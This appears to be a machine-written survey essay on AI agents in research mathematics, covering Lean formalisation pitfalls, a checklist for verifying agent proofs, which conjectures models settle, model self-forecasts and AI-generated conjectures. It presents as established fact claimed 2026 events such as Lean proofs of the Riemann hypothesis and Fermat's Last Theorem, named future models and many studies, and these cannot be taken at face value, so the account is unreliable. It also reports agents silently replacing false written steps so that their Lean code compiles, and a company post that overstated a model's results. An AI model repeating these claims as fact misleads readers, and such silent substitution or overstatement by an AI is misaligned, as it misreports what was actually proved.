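A formal statement can look right but be wrong. Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean will accept the statement as properly written, but nobody will be able to prove it, so this kind of mistake tends to be noticed.

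An empty statement is more dangerous because it has an easy proof. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 0 − 3 as 0. Suppose someone formalises Schmitt's inequality and writes the total of the exponents as 3g − 3 + n, for curves of genus g with n marked points. When g = 0 and n = 6, the correct total is 3, but Lean gets 0 + 6 = 6. The space has dimension 3, so every integral whose exponents add up to 6 is zero. Both sides of the formal inequality are therefore zero in genus 0, and the theorem would be true there even if the real inequality were false. The formula is right in every higher genus, so testing it in genus 2 would not reveal the mistake.

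Both mistakes are easy to spot in a two-line statement, but some statements are far longer. Buzzard's example is a formal version of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. Mathlib still lacks some of the definitions the statement needs, such as the cycle class map, which assigns a topological class to each subvariety.

Buzzard gives another example, from group theory. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups. The essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines of code, and he has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list.

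Buzzard considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. It is good evidence against some mistakes. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and could not have a proof. But if one definition were so loose that it covered every finite group, the theorem would be true but nearly worthless, and a correct proof would not reveal the mistake.

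Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that Buzzard counts as having Lean code, about 38 have code in which the paper's main theorem never appears. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "includes Lean code" next to the title could easily have assumed it did.

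### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Even if the formal statement is right, a valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the written proof is correct, because the two may use different arguments. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra for a Lean version of a "proof" that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. Astra found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof of the claim.

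This happens because agents usually revise their code until Lean accepts it, without any check that the code matches the written argument. If a written step is false, the agent can only succeed by replacing it.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof from September that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest lemma in the Lean code uses m + 5. Both proofs sum a series over a two-dimensional grid, but the terms shrink as the inverse third power of the distance from the centre in the paper and as the inverse fourth power in the Lean code. The faster decay requires an extra derivative. A later bound on the pressure and the method used to prove it also differ.

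None of this casts doubt on the main theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has established it, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But anyone who wants to cite the lemma with m + 4 derivatives can't rely on Lean's check, which covers only the weaker lemma. Bastounis and colleagues recommend ordinary peer review for the written proof.

The same paper contains a theorem that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is strictly harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and no computer can solve it in every case. This worst-case result rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but it gives no reason to think that a typical paper in algebraic geometry is impossible to translate.

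### How much algebraic geometry Lean now covers

Coverage grew greatly in November 2026, when Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a formal version of the entire Stacks Project, an open reference work of about 7,500 pages on the foundations of algebraic geometry. The formal version has some 16 million lines. It fills several of the gaps that Buzzard and his colleagues had listed in February, because the book has chapters on algebraic stacks, intersection theory and the moduli of curves. It does not cover everything a recent conjecture might mention. For example, the book has no chapter on the ψ classes in Schmitt's inequality.

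Axiom Math divides the library into StacksCore and StacksFrontier. StacksCore contains code that a person has compared with the original text and brought up to Mathlib's standards. StacksFrontier contains AI-written code that nobody has yet reviewed in this way. Lean has checked the proofs in both. If a conjecture's formal statement uses a definition from StacksFrontier, someone should read that definition, and the ones it depends on, before relying on the result.

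*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) calls the consequences of skipping this work "semantic debt". Guu's project joined two large formal libraries to prove a famous theorem about the largest sporadic group. A library can still compile after its users lose track of what its definitions mean, and an update to one library can change the meaning of a theorem in another. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, but fear that rushing it and doing it badly would cause lasting damage.

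Geometers may soon face this in practice. On 6 December 2026, *Resolutions* (Bhatt and Kollár, 2026) released about 4.5 million lines of Lean from a person who wished to remain anonymous. The code gives a proof of resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic. Resolving a variety means replacing it with a smooth one that maps onto it and agrees with it almost everywhere. For example, the curve y² = x³ has a sharp point at the origin, and the map t → (t², t³) resolves it with a straight line. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that this is always possible in characteristic 0, but the general case in positive characteristic had remained open.

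The code compiled on Bhatt and Kollár's computer over several days. They also posted explanations that a language model wrote from reading the code, but they do not vouch for these explanations, so a geometer who wants to use the theorem should start with the formal statement and its definitions.

### The Riemann hypothesis: checked and not yet understood

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 shows how convincing a Lean check can be when the statement is short and standard. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, there was no paper to referee, only a four-page note and the code. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, using four questions that Buzzard had published the week before.

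| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools found an exact match |
| Could the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it, including two with proofs of their own correctness |

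Even compiling such a large proof can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran it in a sandbox, since unfamiliar code could in principle delete his files.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the checks on University of Waterloo computers. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and nanoda accepted the roughly 1.5 million definitions and results behind them.

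Nobody had to read those 1.5 million items to trust the theorem. Its statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, so a badly chosen definition inside the proof can't change what the theorem means, though it could mislead someone who reuses an intermediate result. This is why the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check than a formal proof of the Hodge conjecture would be, even if that proof were much shorter.

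Understanding the proof is a separate task that has barely begun. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, a reader would need nearly 14 years. Rubinstein has used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further statements, but it does not prove any of the 13 outright.

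Torres reports that Terence Tao ranked this result as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted proofs announced that day. One of the others, a proof that the Euler equations for fluids can break down, came with a text people can read. Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but can't yet easily tell which ideas in its proof were essential or where else they might work.

### Checking that a result is new

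In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. He deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue of these problems, replied that it badly misrepresented what had happened. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, which the catalogue listed as open only because Bloom had not known about those papers.

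The searches were still useful because they found papers that the catalogue's maintainer had missed. A model with web access is therefore a good tool for checking novelty if someone asks it to look for earlier solutions and then opens the papers it finds. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because an earlier solution may use different terminology or appear somewhere unexpected, like the Chinese contest problem that matched one of the Erdős problems in January 2026.

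It helps to search the literature for the agent's key lemma or counterexample as well as for the conjecture. Someone may have proved the lemma in another field without mentioning the conjecture, and the conjecture may follow from it in one line. A counterexample may already appear in a paper that studies it for other reasons. For a recent conjecture, the first places to look are the latest version of the paper that posed it and any later preprints. These had already settled some of the conjectures in the random sample.

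### An order of checks for a recent conjecture

Suppose a preprint posted a few months ago contains a conjecture about moduli spaces of curves, and an agent has produced a proof of it. It makes sense to begin with checks that take little effort and could make further checking unnecessary.

1. Write out the exact statement with every convention it depends on, such as whether the curves may be singular and which genera and numbers of marked points it covers. Try the smallest cases, and ask the conjecture's author about anything ambiguous. If the agent solved the wrong problem, there is no need to check its proof.

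2. Search for an existing solution, starting with revisions of the preprint and papers that cite it. Then search for the agent's main lemma, in the language of neighbouring fields too.

3. Recompute small cases with separate code, testing the lemmas as well as the theorem. For an explicit counterexample, check every hypothesis and the failure of the conclusion.

4. Open every source the proof cites. Confirm that the theorem is there and that its hypotheses hold, especially those about characteristic, properness and smoothness, which are easy to lose when an agent quotes from memory.

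5. Run OSVerify or a similar reviewer, preferably on a model from a different company from the one that wrote the proof. After any repair, review the whole proof again, since the repair may be wrong too.

6. Ask a specialist to read it. Point out the steps that carry the main difficulty, and include the results of the earlier checks and any objections that the reviewer raised and you dismissed.

7. Formalise as much as is practical. If the whole theorem is out of reach, formalise the algebraic or combinatorial core and state the geometric facts it needs as explicit assumptions. Someone other than the agent should read the formal statement and its definitions. Then run comparator and several kernels.

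An explicit counterexample may need only the first three steps if a computer can verify all its properties. A long proof that others will build on should go through all seven. If the agent delivers a Lean proof from the start, the fifth step matters less for confirming the theorem but is still worthwhile for any written version that people will read and cite.

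## Which conjectures do agents settle, and which do they miss?

An agent's success rate depends heavily on which problems it tries. Aletheia, for example, had very different results on First Proof and the Erdős problems. If mathematicians knew how the conjectures that agents settle differ from the ones they miss, they could choose better problems for agents and tell which results are surprising.

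### Gowers on examples and search

In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that the most famous results by language models were nearly all examples or counterexamples, such as the Jacobian counterexample. Models had also proved general theorems, but these were less famous. He doubts that this pattern is due to a special talent for statements of the form "there exists".

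Logical form does not separate examples from general theorems. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number N such that every odd number above N is a sum of three primes. Formally, this says that a suitable N exists, but mathematicians don't call N an example, because the hard part was proving that three such primes exist for every large odd number. People proving general theorems also often look for things that might exist, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work.

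Gowers suggests instead that models do well because they have extensive mathematical knowledge and work fast, so they can make many attempts that will probably fail. He lists eight ways of finding an example, and this approach suits some better than others.

| Method | What it involves | Gowers's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | Try the field's standard examples | Suits models |
| Standard constructions | Combine known examples, for instance by products or limits | None given |
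| Metavariables | Leave the object unspecified, start proving what it must satisfy, and narrow it down as requirements appear | People may have an edge |
| Proving the opposite | Try to show that no example exists, find the lemma this would need, and attack the lemma | People may have an edge |
| Successive approximation | Work out why a guess fails and repair it | People may have an edge |
| Just do it | Build the object in stages, meeting one requirement at each | Suits models |
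| Random choice | Show that a random object probably works | Suits models, unless the probabilities need new ideas |
| Generic choice | Show that the objects that fail are negligibly few | Suits models |

People may have an edge on problems where the searcher has to judge whether an approach is getting anywhere, an ability Gowers calls a "nose". Suppose a proof needs eight decisions, each with ten plausible options. A blind search has 100 million possible paths, while a mathematician who can always cut the ten options to two, without discarding the right one, has only 256. Speed can make up for poor judgement when there are few decisions, but the advantage of good judgement grows with each additional decision.

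Gowers bases his claim that models lacked this judgement on his own experience. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro often reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. These reports sounded promising at first, but after five of them there was no obvious progress. He points out that published proofs leave out their authors' false starts, so a model cannot learn much from them about when to give up on an idea.

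The random sample of recent conjectures fits this account fairly well. Nearly all the early counterexamples were standard objects or constructions, and apparent progress in a failed attempt did not predict later success. Jenne and colleagues say that Gowers's list influenced their review of counterexamples, which explains why the categories are similar, but the counts still support the account.

### Why Erdős problems suited the models

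Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* attributes AI's success on these problems mainly to their subject matter. Most are in number theory, combinatorics or graph theory, where models have done best. They also vary so widely in difficulty that a model of almost any ability can solve some of them. Thomas Bloom's catalogue helped too, because it collects problems from scattered papers and gives sensible interpretations of the ambiguous ones. Agents working on conjectures from recent preprints usually lack this help.

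Bloom hoped his website would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones. In August 2026, he chose 68 conjectures from that core. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and accepted only Lean proofs of the conjecture or its negation. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. Three of those four had done well on the number-sequence conjectures that Adamczewski used in OEIS Open.

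| Model | Number-sequence conjectures | Selected Erdős conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26% of 492, at most $50 each | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% of 100, at most $200 each | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% of 100, at most $200 each | 0 of 68 |

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures at least once. It settled two of these on every attempt (six of six and four of four) and the other three only on some attempts (two of four, one of three and one of three). Astra tried 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures at least twice, and all 172 of those attempts failed. If each had even a 10% chance of success, about 17 would have succeeded. Astra's results therefore depended much more on the conjecture than on luck.

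### Had anyone seriously tried?

The simplest explanation is that agents settle conjectures people have neglected. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The gap between the two columns above also suggests this, but Bloom chose his 68 problems because they seemed difficult as well as interesting. A problem that resists many attempts is also likely to be hard, so we can't tell from the comparison whether agents solve the other problems because people neglected them or because they are easier.

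Some of the successes were on well-studied problems. One of Astra's five was a question that Erdős asked in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Powers of 2 have this property, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

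Whether people had tried in the right direction may matter more. Most mathematicians believed Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which is false, and so had tried to prove it. In August 2026 Alpöge and Claude answered a question from 1947 by constructing a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which roughly means describing it with complex coordinates that fit together smoothly. Quanta Magazine suggests that people may have missed it because an influential 1996 paper asserted that no such structure could exist.

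### Was the needed tool in another field?

The unit-distance disproof is also the best example of a borrowed tool, since it applies algebraic number theory to a question about points in the plane. A model's training data covers both subjects. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argues that an algebraic number theorist who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but that none had a reason to work on the problem.

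However, another of Astra's five results needed no import, only an elementary induction. It concerns colouring the points of a network so that linked points always have different colours. The network is nearly two-colourable, meaning that two colours are enough for any finite part once a few of its links are deleted. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grew with the size of the part. Astra showed that three colours are always enough if that number grows slowly enough.

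The explanation is also too easy to apply once a proof is known, because a reader can usually trace a technique in almost every proof to some field. To test the idea, experts would have to say in advance which open conjectures probably need a tool from another field, and then compare how often agents settle each group.

### Can a computer search for the answer and check it?

Elliptic curves show both the strength and the limits of computer search. One such curve, y² = x³ − 2, contains the rational point (3, 5), where "rational" means that both coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. The tangent at (3, 5) meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), and drawing more lines produces infinitely many further rational points. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its rational points in this way, apart from a finite set. This curve has rank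 1.

Elliptic curves of high rank are hard to find. The record stood at 28 for eighteen years, until Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, Epoch AI challenged AI systems to find a curve of rank at least 30, hoping that a solution would involve a useful new idea. A submission consists of a curve and 30 points, which a program can check. Claude, working with Alpöge and Ava Howell, had found such a curve by 20 August 2026 and one of rank at least 31 three days later.

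By November the record rank was at least 32. But according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026), the searches used a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. They also didn't answer the main question of whether ranks have an upper limit. Each new record rules out one more possible limit, but no finite list of curves can prove that no limit exists.

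Agents can also fail when a solution would be easy to check. A number is powerful if it is divisible by the square of each of its prime factors, as 8 and 9 are. One of Bloom's 68 conjectures is that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. A counterexample would be just three numbers, but there may not be one, and Astra found neither a counterexample nor a proof.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems ask for a general proof, and three of Astra's five results on their list are proofs of the conjecture as stated. Astra's theorem about three colours counts as a disproof, but it covers every network of a certain kind, so no search for a single object could have produced it. Gowers described this difficulty with logical form.

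### Is the proof short?

Some results have short proofs, which leave less room for error. One paper in OpenAI's October release proves that certain functions related to the zeta function have no Landau–Siegel zeros, exceptional zeros that would disrupt the expected pattern of the primes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians, often using AI themselves, soon found much simpler proofs. One, by Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, is three pages long.

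Andrew Granville and other number theorists had spent decades trying to prove this result, so the proof was not easy to find, even though it is short. Agents have also produced very long proofs. The manuscript on the six-dimensional sphere is 108 pages long, and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer.

Gowers's account suggests that the number of uncertain decisions in a proof matters more than its length. An agent can work through a long proof if it can check each part before starting the next, but it may miss a three-page proof that depends on one idea nobody would think to try. Length also doesn't help in choosing a problem, since nobody knows in advance how long the proof will be.

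### Algebraic geometry, theory and pictures

All four explanations apply to algebraic geometry, but less well. Its recent conjectures are often untested, and even an old question may have had little attention. Kevin Buzzard's *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes how a machine settled a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck with a counterexample that takes about a thousand lines of Lean. Buzzard found this result more interesting than the much longer disproof of an Erdős conjecture.

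Tools from other fields have helped in algebraic geometry, where AxiomProver supplied the number-theoretic formula that Chen and Gendron needed. Objects that an agent can search for are less common there. A polynomial map or an intersection number is easy to compute, but a counterexample may be a whole variety, and the proof that it has the required property can be long. Schmitt's inequality has a short proof only because geometers had already established the facts about ψ classes that it uses. An agent that has to prove such facts again in Lean faces a much longer task.

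Theory-building may be a greater obstacle. Schneier on Security argued in August that AI had not yet solved a problem by developing a substantial new conceptual framework. In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2026) described a related difficulty in his own work in algebraic geometry. Many of his problems ask for a good formula or a nice description of a space's cohomology (algebraic data about its shape), and models had more trouble with these than with problems that ask for a proof or disproof.

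The data do not clearly show that subjects that rely on pictures are also hard for models. Jin and colleagues counted the papers whose authors disclosed that AI had contributed to the mathematics.

| Subject | Papers with such a contribution | Share of the subject's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 397 | 11.7% |
| Algebraic geometry | 95 | 6.5% |
| Geometric topology | 31 | 5.4% |
| Category theory | 8 | 3.7% |
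| Symplectic geometry | 4 | 2.4% |
| Analysis of partial differential equations | 67 | 2.2% |

Geometric topology, which includes the study of knots and surfaces, relies heavily on pictures, but its share is close to that of algebraic geometry. Category theory and symplectic geometry, which rely on elaborate theory, have lower shares, but they also have few papers. Differential equations have the lowest share, though the field relies heavily on neither pictures nor elaborate theory. These figures measure how many mathematicians used AI and said so, which depends on a field's habits as well as on what models can do there.

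### Limits that have already moved

Several of these judgements lasted only a few months. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, published in *Nature*'s issue of 21 May 2026, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. OpenAI had announced the unit-distance disproof the day before. Gowers observed that the most famous results were examples, and this remained true until the autumn, when models proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist and then that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

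Pixton wrote in August that models had not been particularly useful for solving the problems he cared about. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra proposed the family of detectors he used to disprove Faber's conjecture in genus 25.

It is harder to say whether models can now build theory. A proof would convince Gowers if its method surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, a combinatorics question on which a new technique gave a far better bound than any before. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might contain such a method, but mathematicians don't yet understand it well enough to tell. OEIS Open and *FrontierMath Erdős* can't measure progress on open-ended questions, because they contain only statements to prove or refute.

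### Can anyone predict success?

A model's own forecast is a weak predictor of whether a conjecture will be proved. In the random sample, the ratings a model gave beforehand were only slightly higher for the conjectures later proved than for those left unresolved.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested forecasts more directly. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis (the study of shapes using differential equations) that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed unclear, misstated and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's forecasts implied about 54 successes, but it settled nine.

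| Model's forecast | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The forecast percentages were far too high, but their order was useful. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more (24%), and five of the other 70 (7%). If the forecasts were unrelated to the results, a gap at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. It is weaker still because some of the problems were closely linked.

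The model often overestimated how close a plausible reduction was to a finished proof. It gave its highest forecast to a conjecture about minimal surfaces, then reduced it to a set of inequalities it could not prove. Gowers encountered the same error of judgement in conversation.

Expert opinion may be a better guide to which problems agents will fail to solve. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he thought were difficult, and Astra failed on 63 of them even with repeated attempts. But he could not predict which five it would solve, and one of those had been open since 1931.

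### Choosing a conjecture for an agent

The most promising conjecture to give an agent is a precise statement that few people have tried to settle, in an area with standard definitions and small cases that are easy to compute. A geometer with an open-ended question could first have an agent calculate examples, then guess a formula and ask for a proof. Schmitt's inequality and the count of moving flags both began with patterns in small cases.

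It makes sense to ask for a proof or a disproof, and to have some attempts focus on the direction specialists consider unlikely. The wording of the request can also matter. Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on an Erdős problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer.

A geometer with a list of candidate problems can ask a model to rank them and start at the top, ignoring the percentages it gives. A few separate attempts at each problem are worthwhile, because an agent that solves a problem one time in three has about a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts. After that, the money is usually better spent on another problem. A series of ever narrower reductions is a reason to stop, but not a conclusive one, since Pharos found its proof of the Miyaoka–Mori criterion about an hour after Guo and Xie had suggested giving up.

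## What do these experiments show about automating research?

Research includes choosing a conjecture and deciding when to give up on it, which are still mostly jobs for people. Liu describes mathematical research as a loop of six stages. Researchers have tested agents much more thoroughly on the second and third stages than on the others.

| Stage | What it involves | What agents have done |
|---|---|---|
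| Discovery | Noticing patterns and proposing conjectures to explain them | Proposed conjectures, mostly in small studies |
| Problem solving | Proving or refuting a conjecture, or computing an answer | Settled many open problems, some of them famous |
| Verification | Checking a solution | Found errors that experts had missed; written Lean proofs |
| Understanding | Seeing why a proof works, which idea is new and how it connects to other results | Helped experts read difficult proofs |
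| Communication | Writing papers, giving talks and teaching | Written papers, many of them hard to follow |
| Application | Using a result elsewhere in mathematics or in another subject | Built new theorems on published ones |

### Conjectures that build on known theorems

We can check whether a proof is correct, but we have no comparable test for whether a conjecture is good. Truth is not enough, because a computer can generate true statements endlessly without producing an interesting one. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) tried to improve an agent's conjectures by making it record how published theorems build on one another.

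Their agent starts from one paper and follows citations backwards and forwards. It breaks each relevant theorem into a setting, hypotheses and a conclusion. If one theorem builds on another, the agent draws an arrow between them and notes what changed and what new idea the change required. When a chain of arrows suggests a conjecture as the next step, the agent searches the literature and drops the conjecture if someone has already proved or posed it.

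For each of 30 starting papers, Claude Opus 5.5 produced one conjecture with this graph and one without it. Both versions had the same tools, a $7 budget and an hour. Three other models then compared each pair of conjectures in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. Of 90 verdicts, 50 favoured the conjecture made with the graph, 29 favoured the one made without it, and 11 were ties. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers compared the conjectures for those papers without knowing which was which, and preferred the one made with the graph for eight.

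This is modest evidence. Twelve coin tosses would favour the graph at least eight times with a probability of about 19%. The 90 verdicts also come from three judges reading the same 30 pairs, so they are not independent. When Kambhamettu and colleagues counted each paper once, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The judges tended to find the graph's conjectures more significant and more ambitious, but less plausible. An example from the game Wythoff Nim shows how this can happen. Two players take turns removing counters from two piles, either any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move loses from (1, 2), (3, 5), (4, 7) and other pairs in a pattern that the golden ratio determines. The starting paper proves that if someone relabels finitely many positions as wins or losses, the pattern far from the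 start stays essentially the same, apart from a shift by whole numbers.

Both agents tried to extend this to a family of related games and found in simulations that whole-number shifts failed. The ordinary agent returned to the original game, tested 406 alterations and proposed a refinement of the known theorem. The other agent followed the citations to a 2009 theorem in which the shift is a fraction. It worked out a formula for the fraction and conjectured that every finite alteration of every game in the family behaves this way. This conjecture is more interesting than the refinement, but it could be false in many more ways.

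Nobody has proved any of the conjectures from the study. The judges assessed whether each looked worth pursuing, but a conjecture that looks promising can lead nowhere. Researchers could learn more by having agents try to settle all 60 and by checking a few years later whether mathematicians had used any of them. The method also favours conjectures that take the next step from known theorems over those that link distant fields, as Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge.

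### Rediscovering a concept

Discovery can also mean inventing a concept. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on homology, which uses algebra to count holes and took mathematicians more than a century to develop. Homology grew out of attempts to repair and prove a formula that Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1758. He proposed that the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2 for every polyhedron. This holds for a cube, where 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but the answer is 0 for a polyhedron shaped like a picture frame.

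The system has two agents with opposing goals. The Conjecturing agent steers a program that fits formulas to data, while the Skeptical agent controls which data the program uses. If an automatic prover can prove a formula, and some checks don't find it trivial, the Conjecturing agent receives its largest reward and the Skeptical agent receives an equal penalty.

The data describe spheres and tori (doughnut surfaces) cut into triangles. One matrix records which vertices each edge joins, and another records which edges surround each triangle. The program may use the dimensions of these matrices and two standard quantities from linear algebra, rank and nullity. The table shows one sphere and one torus.

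| | Sphere | Torus |
|---|---|---|
| Vertices, V | 315 | 313 |
| Edges, E | 939 | 939 |
| Triangles, F | 626 | 626 |
| Nullity of the edge matrix | 625 | 627 |
| Rank of the triangle matrix | 625 | 625 |
| V − E + F | 2 | 0 |
| b₁, the nullity minus the rank | 0 | 2 |

The last two rows are not in the data, so the system has to find them. The number b₁ comes from homology and is twice the number of holes. For these surfaces, V − E + F = 2 − b₁.

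The full system related the two quantities, but the formula-fitting program alone used neither in its 750 statements. In the full system, 5.7% of statements contained b₁, compared with 3.2% when the agents received no reward for provable statements and 4.6% without the Skeptical agent. Aggarwal and colleagues see a parallel with the history of mathematics, where b₁ also came out of attempts at proof.

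However, people had already done much of the inventive work. They described the surfaces by matrices and supplied the ranks and nullities, so finding b₁ took only one subtraction. Choosing a useful representation and quantities for an unexplored subject would be much harder.

Aggarwal and colleagues also gave the data for spheres and tori to language models and asked for an interesting formula. They counted a run as a success if the model recognised the underlying topology. Across six prompts, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 12 of 60 runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra and three older models never did. With a seventh prompt that hinted at "invariants of shape", Fable succeeded in all ten runs and Astra in one.

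One of Astra's failed answers was a correct formula that described every row exactly, and the prompts didn't include a question about what the data represented. The test therefore measures whether a model looks for what a topologist would find interesting. The failures are surprising because these models were all trained on a great deal of text about homology, but Fable's jump from 20% to 100% suggests that it had the knowledge and usually didn't use it.

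Outside these studies, the clearest case of AI discovery in algebraic geometry is still Claude's remark about balanced exponents, which led to Schmitt's conjecture. ChatGPT picked a graph theory conjecture for Matty Hempstead from a list that people had written.

### After the proof

Researchers can't easily test whether a model understands a proof, but they can compare how models and people build one. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by looking at which earlier results each proof cited. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as they were to the human proofs. This difference was more likely to appear for propositions with more complex proofs, and changing the prompt did not remove it. Readers will recognise less in a proof that takes an unfamiliar route, though the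 route is not necessarily worse.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao observes that AI-written texts often fail to relate a result to earlier work and tend to lack an overview that would help a reader decide whether to keep reading. He expects models to improve considerably at this, although good exposition is a vaguer target than a valid proof.

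Models can already help experts read proofs written by other models. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes how the mathematicians Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol studied OpenAI's September proof about fluid flow. Over several sessions, they used Claude and ChatGPT mainly to decipher the proof's statements. They then checked what they had extracted against the original paper, and two other mathematicians checked it against the Lean code for them.

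Applications outside mathematics may need more than a true theorem. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) makes this point about information theory, which underlies data compression and communication. A theorem may guarantee that a good code exists, but an engineer adapting the code to real equipment needs to understand how it is constructed. None of the agents described so far had to turn a theorem into something an engineer could use.

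### Where the work goes

Suppose proving takes 40% of a mathematician's time (an invented figure). Even if an agent did all of it instantly, the mathematician would work only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would remain. In practice, the remaining work may also grow, because someone has to check and explain each new proof. Tao predicted this shift in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*.

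Submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, suggest how quickly the reviewing load can grow. The public list for the 2027 conference showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences. At three reviews per paper, reviewers would have to write about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400. The total doesn't show how many of the extra papers AI helped to write. But the program committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now requires a video in which an author explains the work.

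OpenAI's October release created a similar backlog overnight. Signal Desk headlined its summary of the reaction with the claim that mathematicians would need years to make sense of the release, but did not attribute that estimate to anyone. The mathematician Scott Armstrong expected that it would take some weeks to understand a single difficult proof, OpenAI's September result on fluid flow.

If each of the release's 372 families of results takes three weeks to review, one reader would need more than 21 years, while 100 readers sharing the work equally would need less than three months. But they could not share it equally, because only a few specialists can judge a given paper, and they have other work. It is therefore reasonable to guess that some results will take years to review, but the most famous ones will probably take less time because they attract readers quickly.

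### Cohn on understanding and credit

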